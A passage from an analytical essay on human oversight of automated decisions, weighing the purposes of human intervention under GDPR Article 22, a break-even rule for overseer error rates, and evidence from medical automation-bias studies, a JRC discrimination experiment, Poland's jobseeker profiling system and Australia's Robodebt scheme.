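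### Judging the individual

The discussion so far has been about human intervention as quality control. Many defenders of human intervention want it for other reasons, and evidence that people correct errors badly does not refute those reasons.

Reuben Binns argued in 2020 that human judgement is necessary for individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. A credit score cannot do this, however accurate it is, because it predicts the behaviour of the woman who applied for €10,000 from that of people with similar payment histories. More data would allow a comparison with people who resemble her more closely, but the score would still depend on what others did. A loan officer can ask why she missed three instalments and consider whether the reason should count in her favour, which is partly a moral question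 that past repayments do not settle.

Officers generalise too. An officer who believes an applicant's explanation probably relies on experience with other applicants. But an officer can also recognise a relevant circumstance that has never come up before, whereas the score is based only on the kinds of information its designers gave it.

Individual justice reduces consistency. If two applicants missed payments because of the same illness and only one mentions it, a sympathetic officer may treat them differently. Green describes this as a permanent tension in the work of judges, teachers and social workers, who must apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's situation.

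Green cites Binns and agrees that decisions involving ethical and contextual analysis require human judgement, but concludes that humans should make these decisions themselves, with help from an algorithm only where research shows a benefit. This seems right for individual justice, because an officer who has already seen the software's refusal may not consider the applicant afresh. Binns's argument therefore supports leaving the decision to a person more clearly than it supports adding a person to an automated process.

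### Being answered by a person

One of the oldest reasons for requiring human intervention is to let people contest decisions. To do that, they need someone who will listen to their objection and can reverse the result. Koulu cites the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who connects contestation with protecting what is "incomputable" about a person. Koulu also cites the philosopher John Danaher, who thinks decision-making procedures are legitimate only if humans can take part in them and understand them. An official who approves a score that nobody can explain does not provide that understanding.

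Dignity is another reason. If the applicant says her employer paid her late, a loan officer can ask a question, admit a mistake or explain why the refusal stands. She may value this even if she does not get the loan, because someone has treated her as a person with reasons.

This works only if the officer could have changed the decision. A sympathetic conversation with someone who has no authority would be a pretence, and perhaps more insulting than an openly automated refusal. An applicant who has often met with prejudice may also prefer the software to a human. Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's view that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable. Koulu notes that legal writers tend to treat the human element as indispensable without explaining why at any length.

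### What people thought of a civil servant

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested whether people affected by a decision view it more favourably when a human takes part. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to tourists, asking about a system that Amsterdam had designed to find illegal holiday rentals. Most thought AI would be useful for screening reports, but many wanted a civil servant to correct its errors and consider the owner's circumstances. One wanted "to talk to someone that can understand what I'm afraid of".

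The researchers then ran an online experiment with 223 participants from the Global North. Each read one of eight versions of a story about a city that sends warning letters to property owners. In half the versions, AI alone decided whether to send the letter. In the others, AI flagged a property, and a civil servant evaluated the output and made the decision. The versions also varied in whether the AI estimated a probability or applied rules, and in whether it used public records or camera footage.

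Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity on scales from −3 to +3, and the fairness of the process on a seven-point scale. Ability, benevolence and integrity come from a standard model of trustworthiness, but they roughly match the competence and character that overseers need according to broader accounts.

| Rating | Effect of adding the civil servant | Share of variation explained |
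|---|---|---|
| Ability | Higher | 32 per cent |
| Integrity | Higher (exploratory analysis) | 24 per cent |
| Benevolence | Higher, from an average of −1.68 to −0.49 | 18 per cent |

In a further exploratory analysis, participants rated the process about 1.25 points fairer when the civil servant decided. Perceived ability and integrity appeared to account for this difference. Each extra point for ability went with 0.42 more points for fairness, and each extra point for integrity with 0.63. Benevolence made no significant difference once the analysis included the other two. This gives Levitina's list mixed support, since people seem to care whether a decision-maker is principled, but kindness may matter less to them than she supposes, at least in law enforcement. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data significantly affected perceived integrity by itself.

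Two earlier experiments, in which the human only supervised the AI, had found no significant difference in perceived fairness between AI alone and AI with a human. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that the civil servant made a difference because this person took the decision. If so, applicants would trust a bank more when a loan officer decides than when an employee monitors the software.

The study did not test decisions made by a human without AI, so it cannot show whether participants would have preferred them. Participants also judged a story about somebody else, and their ratings of benevolence stayed below the midpoint even when a civil servant was involved. More importantly, they rated only a description of the process. A city could describe careful civil servants in its leaflets, employ people who approve whatever the system recommends, and perhaps see the same increase in perceived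 fairness. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people value human intervention, but also lends some support to Green's fear that a human can make a faulty system more acceptable.

### Which account suits which purpose

The accounts of meaningful intervention are easier to compare once the purpose is clear.

| Purpose | What it requires | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Reviews that remove more errors than they add | The organisational account, because only results across many cases can show this; competence is a means to it |
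| Individual justice | Someone who can tell which circumstances matter and weigh them fairly | The accounts based on competence and character |
| Contestation | Someone who examines the objection and can reverse the decision | The Working Party's account, with enough competence to understand the objection |
| Dignity | Honest attention and reasons that the person can understand | The Working Party's account for authority; the character account for how the overseer behaves |
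| Accountability | An organisation that controls its process and can answer for it | The organisational account, or Green's version of it for public authorities |

Green's evidence is strongest against using overseers to correct errors. It also weakens the argument from individual justice, since an officer guided by the score will miss some of the applicant's particular circumstances. It weakens the argument from contestation much less. An applicant who brings a letter from her former employer gives the officer a specific fact to check, which is easier than searching thousands of outputs for mistakes that nobody has pointed out.

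An organisation may need different people for different purposes. A statistician could check a sample of decisions for errors without meeting an applicant, and an officer could handle objections well even if they predicted defaults no better than the software. Article 22 does not specify which of these purposes human intervention serves. If the right to intervention in paragraph 3 exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, a bank should not be able to refuse a hearing on the ground that its software makes fewer mistakes than its staff. It also should not be able to cite the hearings as evidence that the software is accurate.

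## Can competent overseers catch a system's errors?

Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A competent overseer reviews all 1,000 and corrects 60 per cent of the errors, which leaves 20. The overseer also wrongly overrides 4 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 38 new errors. The total is now 58 wrong decisions, eight more than the software would have made alone.

An overseer who corrects three in five errors and leaves 96 per cent of correct outputs untouched may seem competent, but can still introduce more errors than they fix. If a system produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, then in 1,000 outputs this overseer would correct 30 of the 50 errors and wrongly override 38 correct outputs.

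### The break-even rule

Call the system's error rate e, the share of its errors that the overseer corrects h, and the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides f. Per case, review removes h × e errors on average and adds f × (1 − e). It therefore helps only when

h × e > f × (1 − e).

In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030 and the right side is 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038, so review does harm. Dividing both sides by (1 − e) gives the highest f at which an overseer still breaks even. For one who corrects 60 per cent of errors, it depends heavily on how good the software is:

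| System's error rate (e) | Highest f at which review breaks even |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

This restates the condition that more than half of the overrides must be right, but it also shows that an overseer whose accuracy stays the same can start to add more errors than they remove when the software improves. Someone who corrects 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of correct outputs will reduce 50 errors in 1,000 outputs to 39. If an update cuts the software's errors to 10, the same person will raise them to about 24.

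The rule counts all errors equally. If correcting one of the software's errors prevents three times as much harm as a new error causes, the tolerable f triples.

### Seven groups of clinicians

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a more general version of this condition and apply it to seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the software's output and then made a final decision. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate e, h and f for every group.

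| Task | e | h | f | Break-even f | Accuracy, software alone → after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% | 80% → 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% | 70% → 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% | 78% → 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% | 83% → 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 19% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 81% → 80% |
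| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 80% → 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 73% → 80% |

The radiologists who read knee scans corrected two-thirds of the software's errors but made the results worse, because they also overturned a fifth of its correct outputs. The endoscopists who looked at colorectal lesions seldom overturned a correct output, so they improved the results by seven points despite correcting far fewer errors. An employer who tested only whether overseers notice errors would therefore have preferred the radiologists.

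The software in these studies was wrong in 17 to 30 per cent of cases, so overseers had many errors to correct. If the colorectal endoscopists behaved the same way with software that erred in only 5 per cent of cases, they would remove about 21 errors in 1,000 cases and add 52. They would probably override better software less often, but they would have to cut their mistaken overrides by more than half to avoid adding more errors than they removed.

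### Who is more accurate alone

Before seeing the software's output, the clinicians had been slightly more accurate than the software in the three studies where review helped, and less accurate in the other four. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

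| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The first row supports giving a loan officer a score. But for a bank deciding whether to add an officer to a working system, the relevant comparison is with the software alone, and the average result of that comparison depends on whether the officer or the software is better.

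Vaccaro and colleagues discuss experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks, with AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

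That is encouraging for competence requirements in principle, but overseers may be competent by any ordinary standard and still perform worse than the software.

### Wrong advice from language models

More recent experiments have planted errors in the advice that professionals receive from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

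Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all of it came from the three cases with planted errors, scores were around 28 points lower in each of those cases. But the comparison group had correct advice in the same cases, so a physician who ignored every planted error would probably still have scored lower. The 14 points therefore include the effect of lacking correct advice as well as the effect of being misled.

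In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer each dermatology question before seeing the model's answer. After seeing it, the physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones, and their accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They were not simply deferring, since they kept their answer about 65 per cent of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong. Even so, they were no more accurate than the model alone.

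Experts who rarely change their judgements to match a system's can also introduce more errors than they correct when they do. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI support. They switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, while 29 did the reverse. Under time pressure, the frequency of harmful switches stayed at about 7 per cent, but the resulting estimates were less accurate.

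In all these experiments the software gave a wrong answer that somebody could dispute, but software can also overlook a problem and show nothing to dispute. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI's prompts. A loan officer who opens only the files that the software flags as suspicious may likewise miss problems in the rest.

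### What experience in the field adds

The best-known test of whether experience helps people catch a system's errors is the 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
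|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the software's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced. At these rates, an inexperienced reader would assess about 25 of the 40 test mammograms correctly and a very experienced one between 28 and 29, while accepting every suggestion would get 28 right. Inexperienced readers thus did worse than the software alone and very experienced readers roughly matched it, in a test where the software was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use are.

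Studies of other tasks suggest the same. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI output reduced accuracy by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, on ear infections, is more informative because it covers both kinds of mistake. Doctors with at least 11 years' experience were less likely than medical students to follow the supposed AI when it was wrong, and less likely to stick with their own error when it was right. If that holds generally, field expertise improves oversight by both raising h and lowering f.

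An advantage for experts may not hold generally. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier research, compares how much experts and non-experts gained from AI assistance in 17 studies. Nine found similar gains, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts. Four other comparisons found that experts followed the AI less often than novices, but seven found no clear relationship.

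Overseers can also err by relying on a system too little, a problem that the law's focus on rubber-stamping leaves out. In a study of 227 doctors, an AI for radiologists outperformed 78 per cent of them on a standard measure, yet on average they gained nothing from seeing its output. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that the doctors gave the output too little weight (talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review that found such under-reliance more common than over-reliance.

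### Knowing when the system is wrong

An experienced lender may know nothing about the credit-scoring model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether giving physicians a little information about the system helped. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

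That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so the gain could have come from either. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because a general accuracy figure shows how many recommendations are wrong but not which ones. If so, the physicians benefited more from a second opinion by other software than from understanding ChatGPT.

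The break-even rule shows why knowing where the errors are helps so much. Suppose the software can mark 100 of its 1,000 outputs as doubtful, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The overseer from the first example reviews only those 100, correcting 18 errors and spoiling about three of the 70 correct outputs. The total number of errors falls to about 35, whereas it rose to 58 when the same person reviewed everything. Rajpurkar proposes a similar division for radiology, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the others. The drawback for a bank is that 900 applicants get an automated decision.

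People can also learn a system's weaknesses by finding out when it was wrong, but experiments rarely give them the chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Results tended to be better with such feedback (g = +0.12, against −0.17 without), but neither figure differed clearly from zero. No experiment varied the feedback itself.

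Loan officers may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. If they practised on closed files and cases with planted errors, the bank could tell them the same day.

### When explanations help

A 2021 experiment casts doubt on the hope that explanations let overseers recognize a bad output. According to the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. Their choices became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

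Chanda and colleagues found something similar with citations, which are meant to encourage checking. Physicians in their study judged whether the sources the model displayed supported its answer.

| Situation | No source seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 76.9% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 92% | 34.8% |

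The last row rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, busy readers seem to struggle to notice when a source concerns the right disease and drug but does not establish the answer. A longer explanation may not help either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that when a language model gave biased answers about rare blood diseases, letting physicians read its reasoning did not reduce the effect of the bias.

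Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect. Berger and colleagues think this average hides two opposite results. When participants saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they also learned the right answers, the combination tended to do better (g = +0.30), although the interval for that estimate includes zero.

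Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem from scratch. An officer who is told "Refused because of three missed instalments" can look up the instalments and find that they belong to another customer, whereas a ranking of 300 variables by their influence on the score does not make the decision easier to check than to redo.

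### Training against automation bias

In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, it included no untrained physicians. Without the course, the 44 physicians might have lost the same 14 points or twice as many. The trial does show that 20 hours of training doesn't make people immune to wrong advice, which should worry any organisation that relies on a half-day session.

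Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what people call automation bias may be a general difficulty in judging advice under uncertainty, and training people about AI systems might also do little to reduce it.

Training can also make review worse if it makes overseers more suspicious of correct and incorrect outputs alike. An overseer who corrects 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of correct outputs would reduce 50 errors in 1,000 outputs to 39. If a stern course on the dangers of AI raised those rates to 70 and 4 per cent, the total would rise to 53. The overseer would still score higher on a test made up only of planted errors, so organisations need to test staff on correct outputs too.

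### Answering before seeing the output

Another remedy is to hide the output until the overseer has reached a provisional view. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but that doesn't necessarily improve final decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 American physicians to see a customised GPT-4 system's analysis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it before scored 85 per cent and those who saw it after scored 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. The difference between the two groups was not significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

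Overseers may reject correct outputs partly because people tend to defend an answer once they have committed to it. In all seven of Campagner and colleagues' studies, clinicians answered before seeing the software's output, and four groups still did worse than the software. In the bleeding study, clinicians kept their wrong answer in 649 of the 1,025 cases where they were initially wrong and the software was right. Answering first probably helps overseers resist wrong outputs but also makes them resist correct ones, so it is a better safeguard with weak software than with strong software.

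Everett and colleagues also noticed that physicians' answers influenced the AI. When the AI received the physician's answer first, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first. A bank that wants two independent opinions would have to hide the officer's view from the software as well.

### From experiments to a loan office

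Researchers plant many errors in experiments so that there are enough to measure. In the Pakistani trial, physicians in the flawed-advice group received wrong recommendations in three of six cases, and in the mammography study 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong. When half of all outputs are wrong, a safeguard breaks even if f equals h, so almost any increase in suspicion helps overall. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it breaks even only if f is about a hundredth of h. A safeguard that works at the higher error rate, including the traffic light, could easily do harm at the lower one.

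Short sessions also can't show how attention changes when the software is right for weeks on end. Participants know they are being studied, and their mistakes usually harm no one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, all of which differ between a laboratory and an office.

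Some of these differences favour real overseers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias among experts doing tasks from their own work than among, for instance, online workers guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Laboratory participants also usually have no more facts than the software, whereas a loan officer can telephone the applicant's employer. Experiments with fixed case files cannot measure that advantage.

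Most of these studies also come from medicine, where a biopsy or an expert panel can usually settle who was right. Their percentages don't apply to decisions about credit or benefits, though the break-even rule does.

Evidence from everyday medical practice is mixed. Sweden's MASAI trial assigned more than 105,000 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, with 44 per cent less reading work and no increase in cancers that surfaced between screenings. Trained people and a well-tested system can work well together, but the trial compared that combination with people alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the software.

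After four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI into routine colonoscopies, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they performed without it, down from 28.4 per cent in the three months before. The study had no control group, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If using AI caused the decline, the results of a competence test taken when an overseer was appointed would soon be out of date.

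### Results that would decide the matter

A bank could test competence requirements directly by randomly assigning files to officers who meet the requirements and officers who do not. Both groups would need the same time, authority, screens and freedom to seek further information. Errors should appear in the files about as often as the software makes them in practice, and the test should last for months. The bank would then calculate h and f for each group.

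| Possible result, with 50 errors in 1,000 outputs | Competent officers | Other officers |
|---|---|---|
| Competence makes review worthwhile | h = 70%, f = 1%: about 25 errors remain | h = 40%, f = 3%: about 59 |
| Competence makes no difference | h = 40%, f = 3%: about 59 | h = 40%, f = 3%: about 59 |
| Competence helps, but not enough | h = 60%, f = 4%: 58 | h = 30%, f = 6%: 92 |

The first result would justify the requirement and the second would discredit it. The third would be harder to interpret, because competent officers would do far better than the others, but the bank would still make fewer mistakes with no review at all. Green doubts that people can perform the oversight that laws demand, and he could accept that competence matters without changing his conclusion. A defender of the requirement could answer that the bank should send competent officers only the doubtful files, or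 that people want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy.

The mammography figures look most like the third result, since experience helped greatly but brought readers only to about break-even. The spinal X-ray study looks more like the first. To find out which kind of competence matters, the bank would also have to vary lending experience, instruction about the scoring model and training against automation bias separately, because testing only officers who have all three wouldn't show the effect of each.

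The fewer errors a system makes, the more cases such a trial needs. At an error rate of 1 per cent, an officer who corrects 60 per cent of errors does more good than harm if f is 0.3 per cent, but only breaks even if f is 0.6 per cent. Distinguishing these two rates with the usual statistical confidence would take about 7,800 correct outputs in each group. A bank with 50,000 applications a year could run a trial of that size, but a small benefits office probably could not and would have to rely on results from elsewhere.

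## Do results depend on the overseer or on the organisation?

Suppose a loan officer regularly lets wrongful refusals stand. If he does it because he doesn't care about applicants, the bank should choose or train its officers differently. If he does it because his manager counts finished files and complains about overrides, his replacement will probably soon do the same, and the bank should change the targets instead. The European Commission drew a similar distinction when it described a study of discrimination in AI-assisted decisions, asking whether misuse calls for hard measures against people with bad intentions or softer help for people with good ones.

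### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is a study from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. It reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

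The applicants were 528 members of the public who, earlier in 2023, had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, which was then tripled, and chose how much to return. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and lenders earned whatever their borrower had returned. Both knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

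The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. The first group, of 460, decided alone. The second, of 474, saw grades from a "fair" system, which left out gender and nationality. The third, of 477, saw grades from a "generic" system, which used both and gave better grades to men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

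Without AI, the professionals chose a woman over a similar man about 54 per cent of the time. The report's regression also implies that Germans chose an Italian over a similar German about 44 per cent of the time, and that Italians did so about 51 per cent of the time.

The fair system removed the preference for women, but German professionals still favoured Germans about as much as before. This supports the view that results depend on the overseer, because nationality still influenced decisions after it was removed from the software.

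The generic system shifted choices towards men and Germans despite the warning. The shift against Italians was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when deciding alone. These results favour the view that results depend on the organisation, because similar people decided differently depending on which software they had, and employers choose the software.

The size of the effect on women is less clear. In the report's detailed analysis, the generic system reduced the overall preference for women and produced a bias against them among male professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, describes an overall reversal from preference for women to discrimination against them.

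Participants had also stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those who said they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, and this link was about equally strong whether they used the fair system, the generic system or no system. So the software influenced people's choices but did not make their own preferences matter less. An employer that wanted fair decisions would have had to address both the software and the preferences of the people using it.

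### Ignoring advice that would have paid

The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They would have earned more by following the advice.

| Group | Repaid on a loan of 100 units: their choices | If they had followed the AI | Sums solved by the person hired: their choices | If they had followed the AI |
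|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

People ignored advice that would have made them money, but this is weak evidence that incentives hardly matter. Ten units were worth only 43 cents, and nobody learned during the task whether a choice had paid off. A bonus or the risk of dismissal could affect behaviour much more.

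The results also cast doubt on selecting overseers by asking about their attitudes. Although 51 per cent of the professionals said they preferred male applicants, those who decided without AI favoured women. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute these mismatches partly to people's wish to give acceptable answers and partly to their poor insight into their own decisions. A bank would therefore learn more from an officer's past decisions than from a questionnaire about fairness.

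### "A bank is there to make money"

The finding about company interests comes from interviews with 13 participants and two follow-up workshops, not from the experiment. Interviewees generally saw themselves as representing their employer. One asked whose perspective to take, the candidate's or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Several said they would follow company instructions even if these favoured certain groups, and some accepted a discriminatory recommendation as long as it fitted the company's strategy.

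Most did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination by AI systems. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. This suggests that the organisation matters more than the individual, because people who might have objected thought it was not their job to do so.

That conclusion rests on only thirteen volunteers, though, and they were describing their own behaviour, which participants in the same study had done inaccurately. The experiment had no managers, file targets or company policy, so it could not test whether professionals discriminate more when their employer wants them to. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the study that oversight should shift from individuals to an integrated system. That may be good advice, but the researchers did not test such a system.

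They also give a reason not to trust organisations too much. An employer whose unwritten norms favour one group may design its oversight around those norms, and a conscientious reviewer who departs from them will then seem to be at fault.

### One in a hundred

Poland's job centres are an example of overseers who do have managers. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. The software used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined what help someone could apply for. About two-thirds of people went into the middle group, which received most of the resources. Around 30 per cent went into the group with the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres offered them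 little.

Advisers could change the automated result, but early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The main reason was a lack of time to consider cases in detail, though the fear of punishment that the Dutch authority described also played a part.

It is hard to believe the software was right in the other 99, because in a government evaluation 80 per cent of local job centres said the system should change, and 44 per cent found profiling useless in their daily work. The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the group that received little help.

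The strongest evidence for the organisational view is how much practice differed between offices. In many offices the computer in effect made the decision, while in others advisers treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. AlgorithmWatch links these differences to local organisational culture. All the offices worked under the same national law and used the same software, so neither can explain the differences. But the staff may also have differed, and nobody seems to have measured their dispositions. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped frontline oversight, and professionalism at least partly concerns the people doing the work.

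Individual advisers probably also had more influence than the override rate suggests. They asked jobseekers questions such as "What is the main obstacle to returning to the job market?" and matched the answer to one of 22 options. An answer such as "I can't work evenings because of my children" might fit more than one option, and the adviser's choice could affect the score without being recorded as an override. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised staff to conceal the questionnaire and its standard answers from jobseekers, to prevent abuse. Jobseekers therefore could not easily tell whether their answers had been matched fairly, which made fair treatment more dependent on the adviser's honesty and care.

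The law made this worse by giving jobseekers no right to challenge the profile or demand human intervention. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, called for a right of appeal after collecting statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewing officials and unemployed people. It also went to court to obtain the scoring rules. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system on the fairly formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019. Outside institutions thus ended a system that the advisers had hardly ever overridden.

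Telling Polish advisers about automation bias would not have given them more time or less reason to fear their supervisors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues similarly that the EU's current law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

### The objectors in Robodebt

Staff and lawyers objected to Australia's Robodebt scheme, but it continued. Robodebt compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records, and demanded repayment where the two seemed not to match. Its main error was to spread annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits only in the other half, when she earned nothing. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight she claimed benefits.

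The findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, suggest that pressure on reviewers only partly explains what happened. Secondary accounts often focus on that pressure; the EDPS, for example, concentrates on performance targets. Before the scheme, staff used income averages more sparingly and could ask employers for payroll records. The scheme made recipients responsible for disproving the average, and from 2016 its online version could raise a debt without any employee examining the case. The government had thus removed much of the human review that better targets might have improved. Targets also mattered at higher levels, because the government had counted the expected savings in its 2015 budget.

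In 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated in this way would not be consistent with social security law. The proposal sent to ministers the following year did not mention the problem. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns about wrong debts with senior officials, including the head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, but they did not stop it.

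Independent review helped individuals but did not correct the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that an average alone could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people outside the cases learned of them. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, while facing a Federal Court challenge. By then it had unlawfully recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

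Robodebt is strong evidence against relying on the character of frontline staff, because those who behaved well could not stop the scheme. But it doesn't show that character is unimportant, since the officials who received the warnings also had a choice, and they had far more power than Taylor. If any group needed integrity and courage, it was the senior managers, whom most proposals for assessing overseers leave out.

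### Planning for bad overseers

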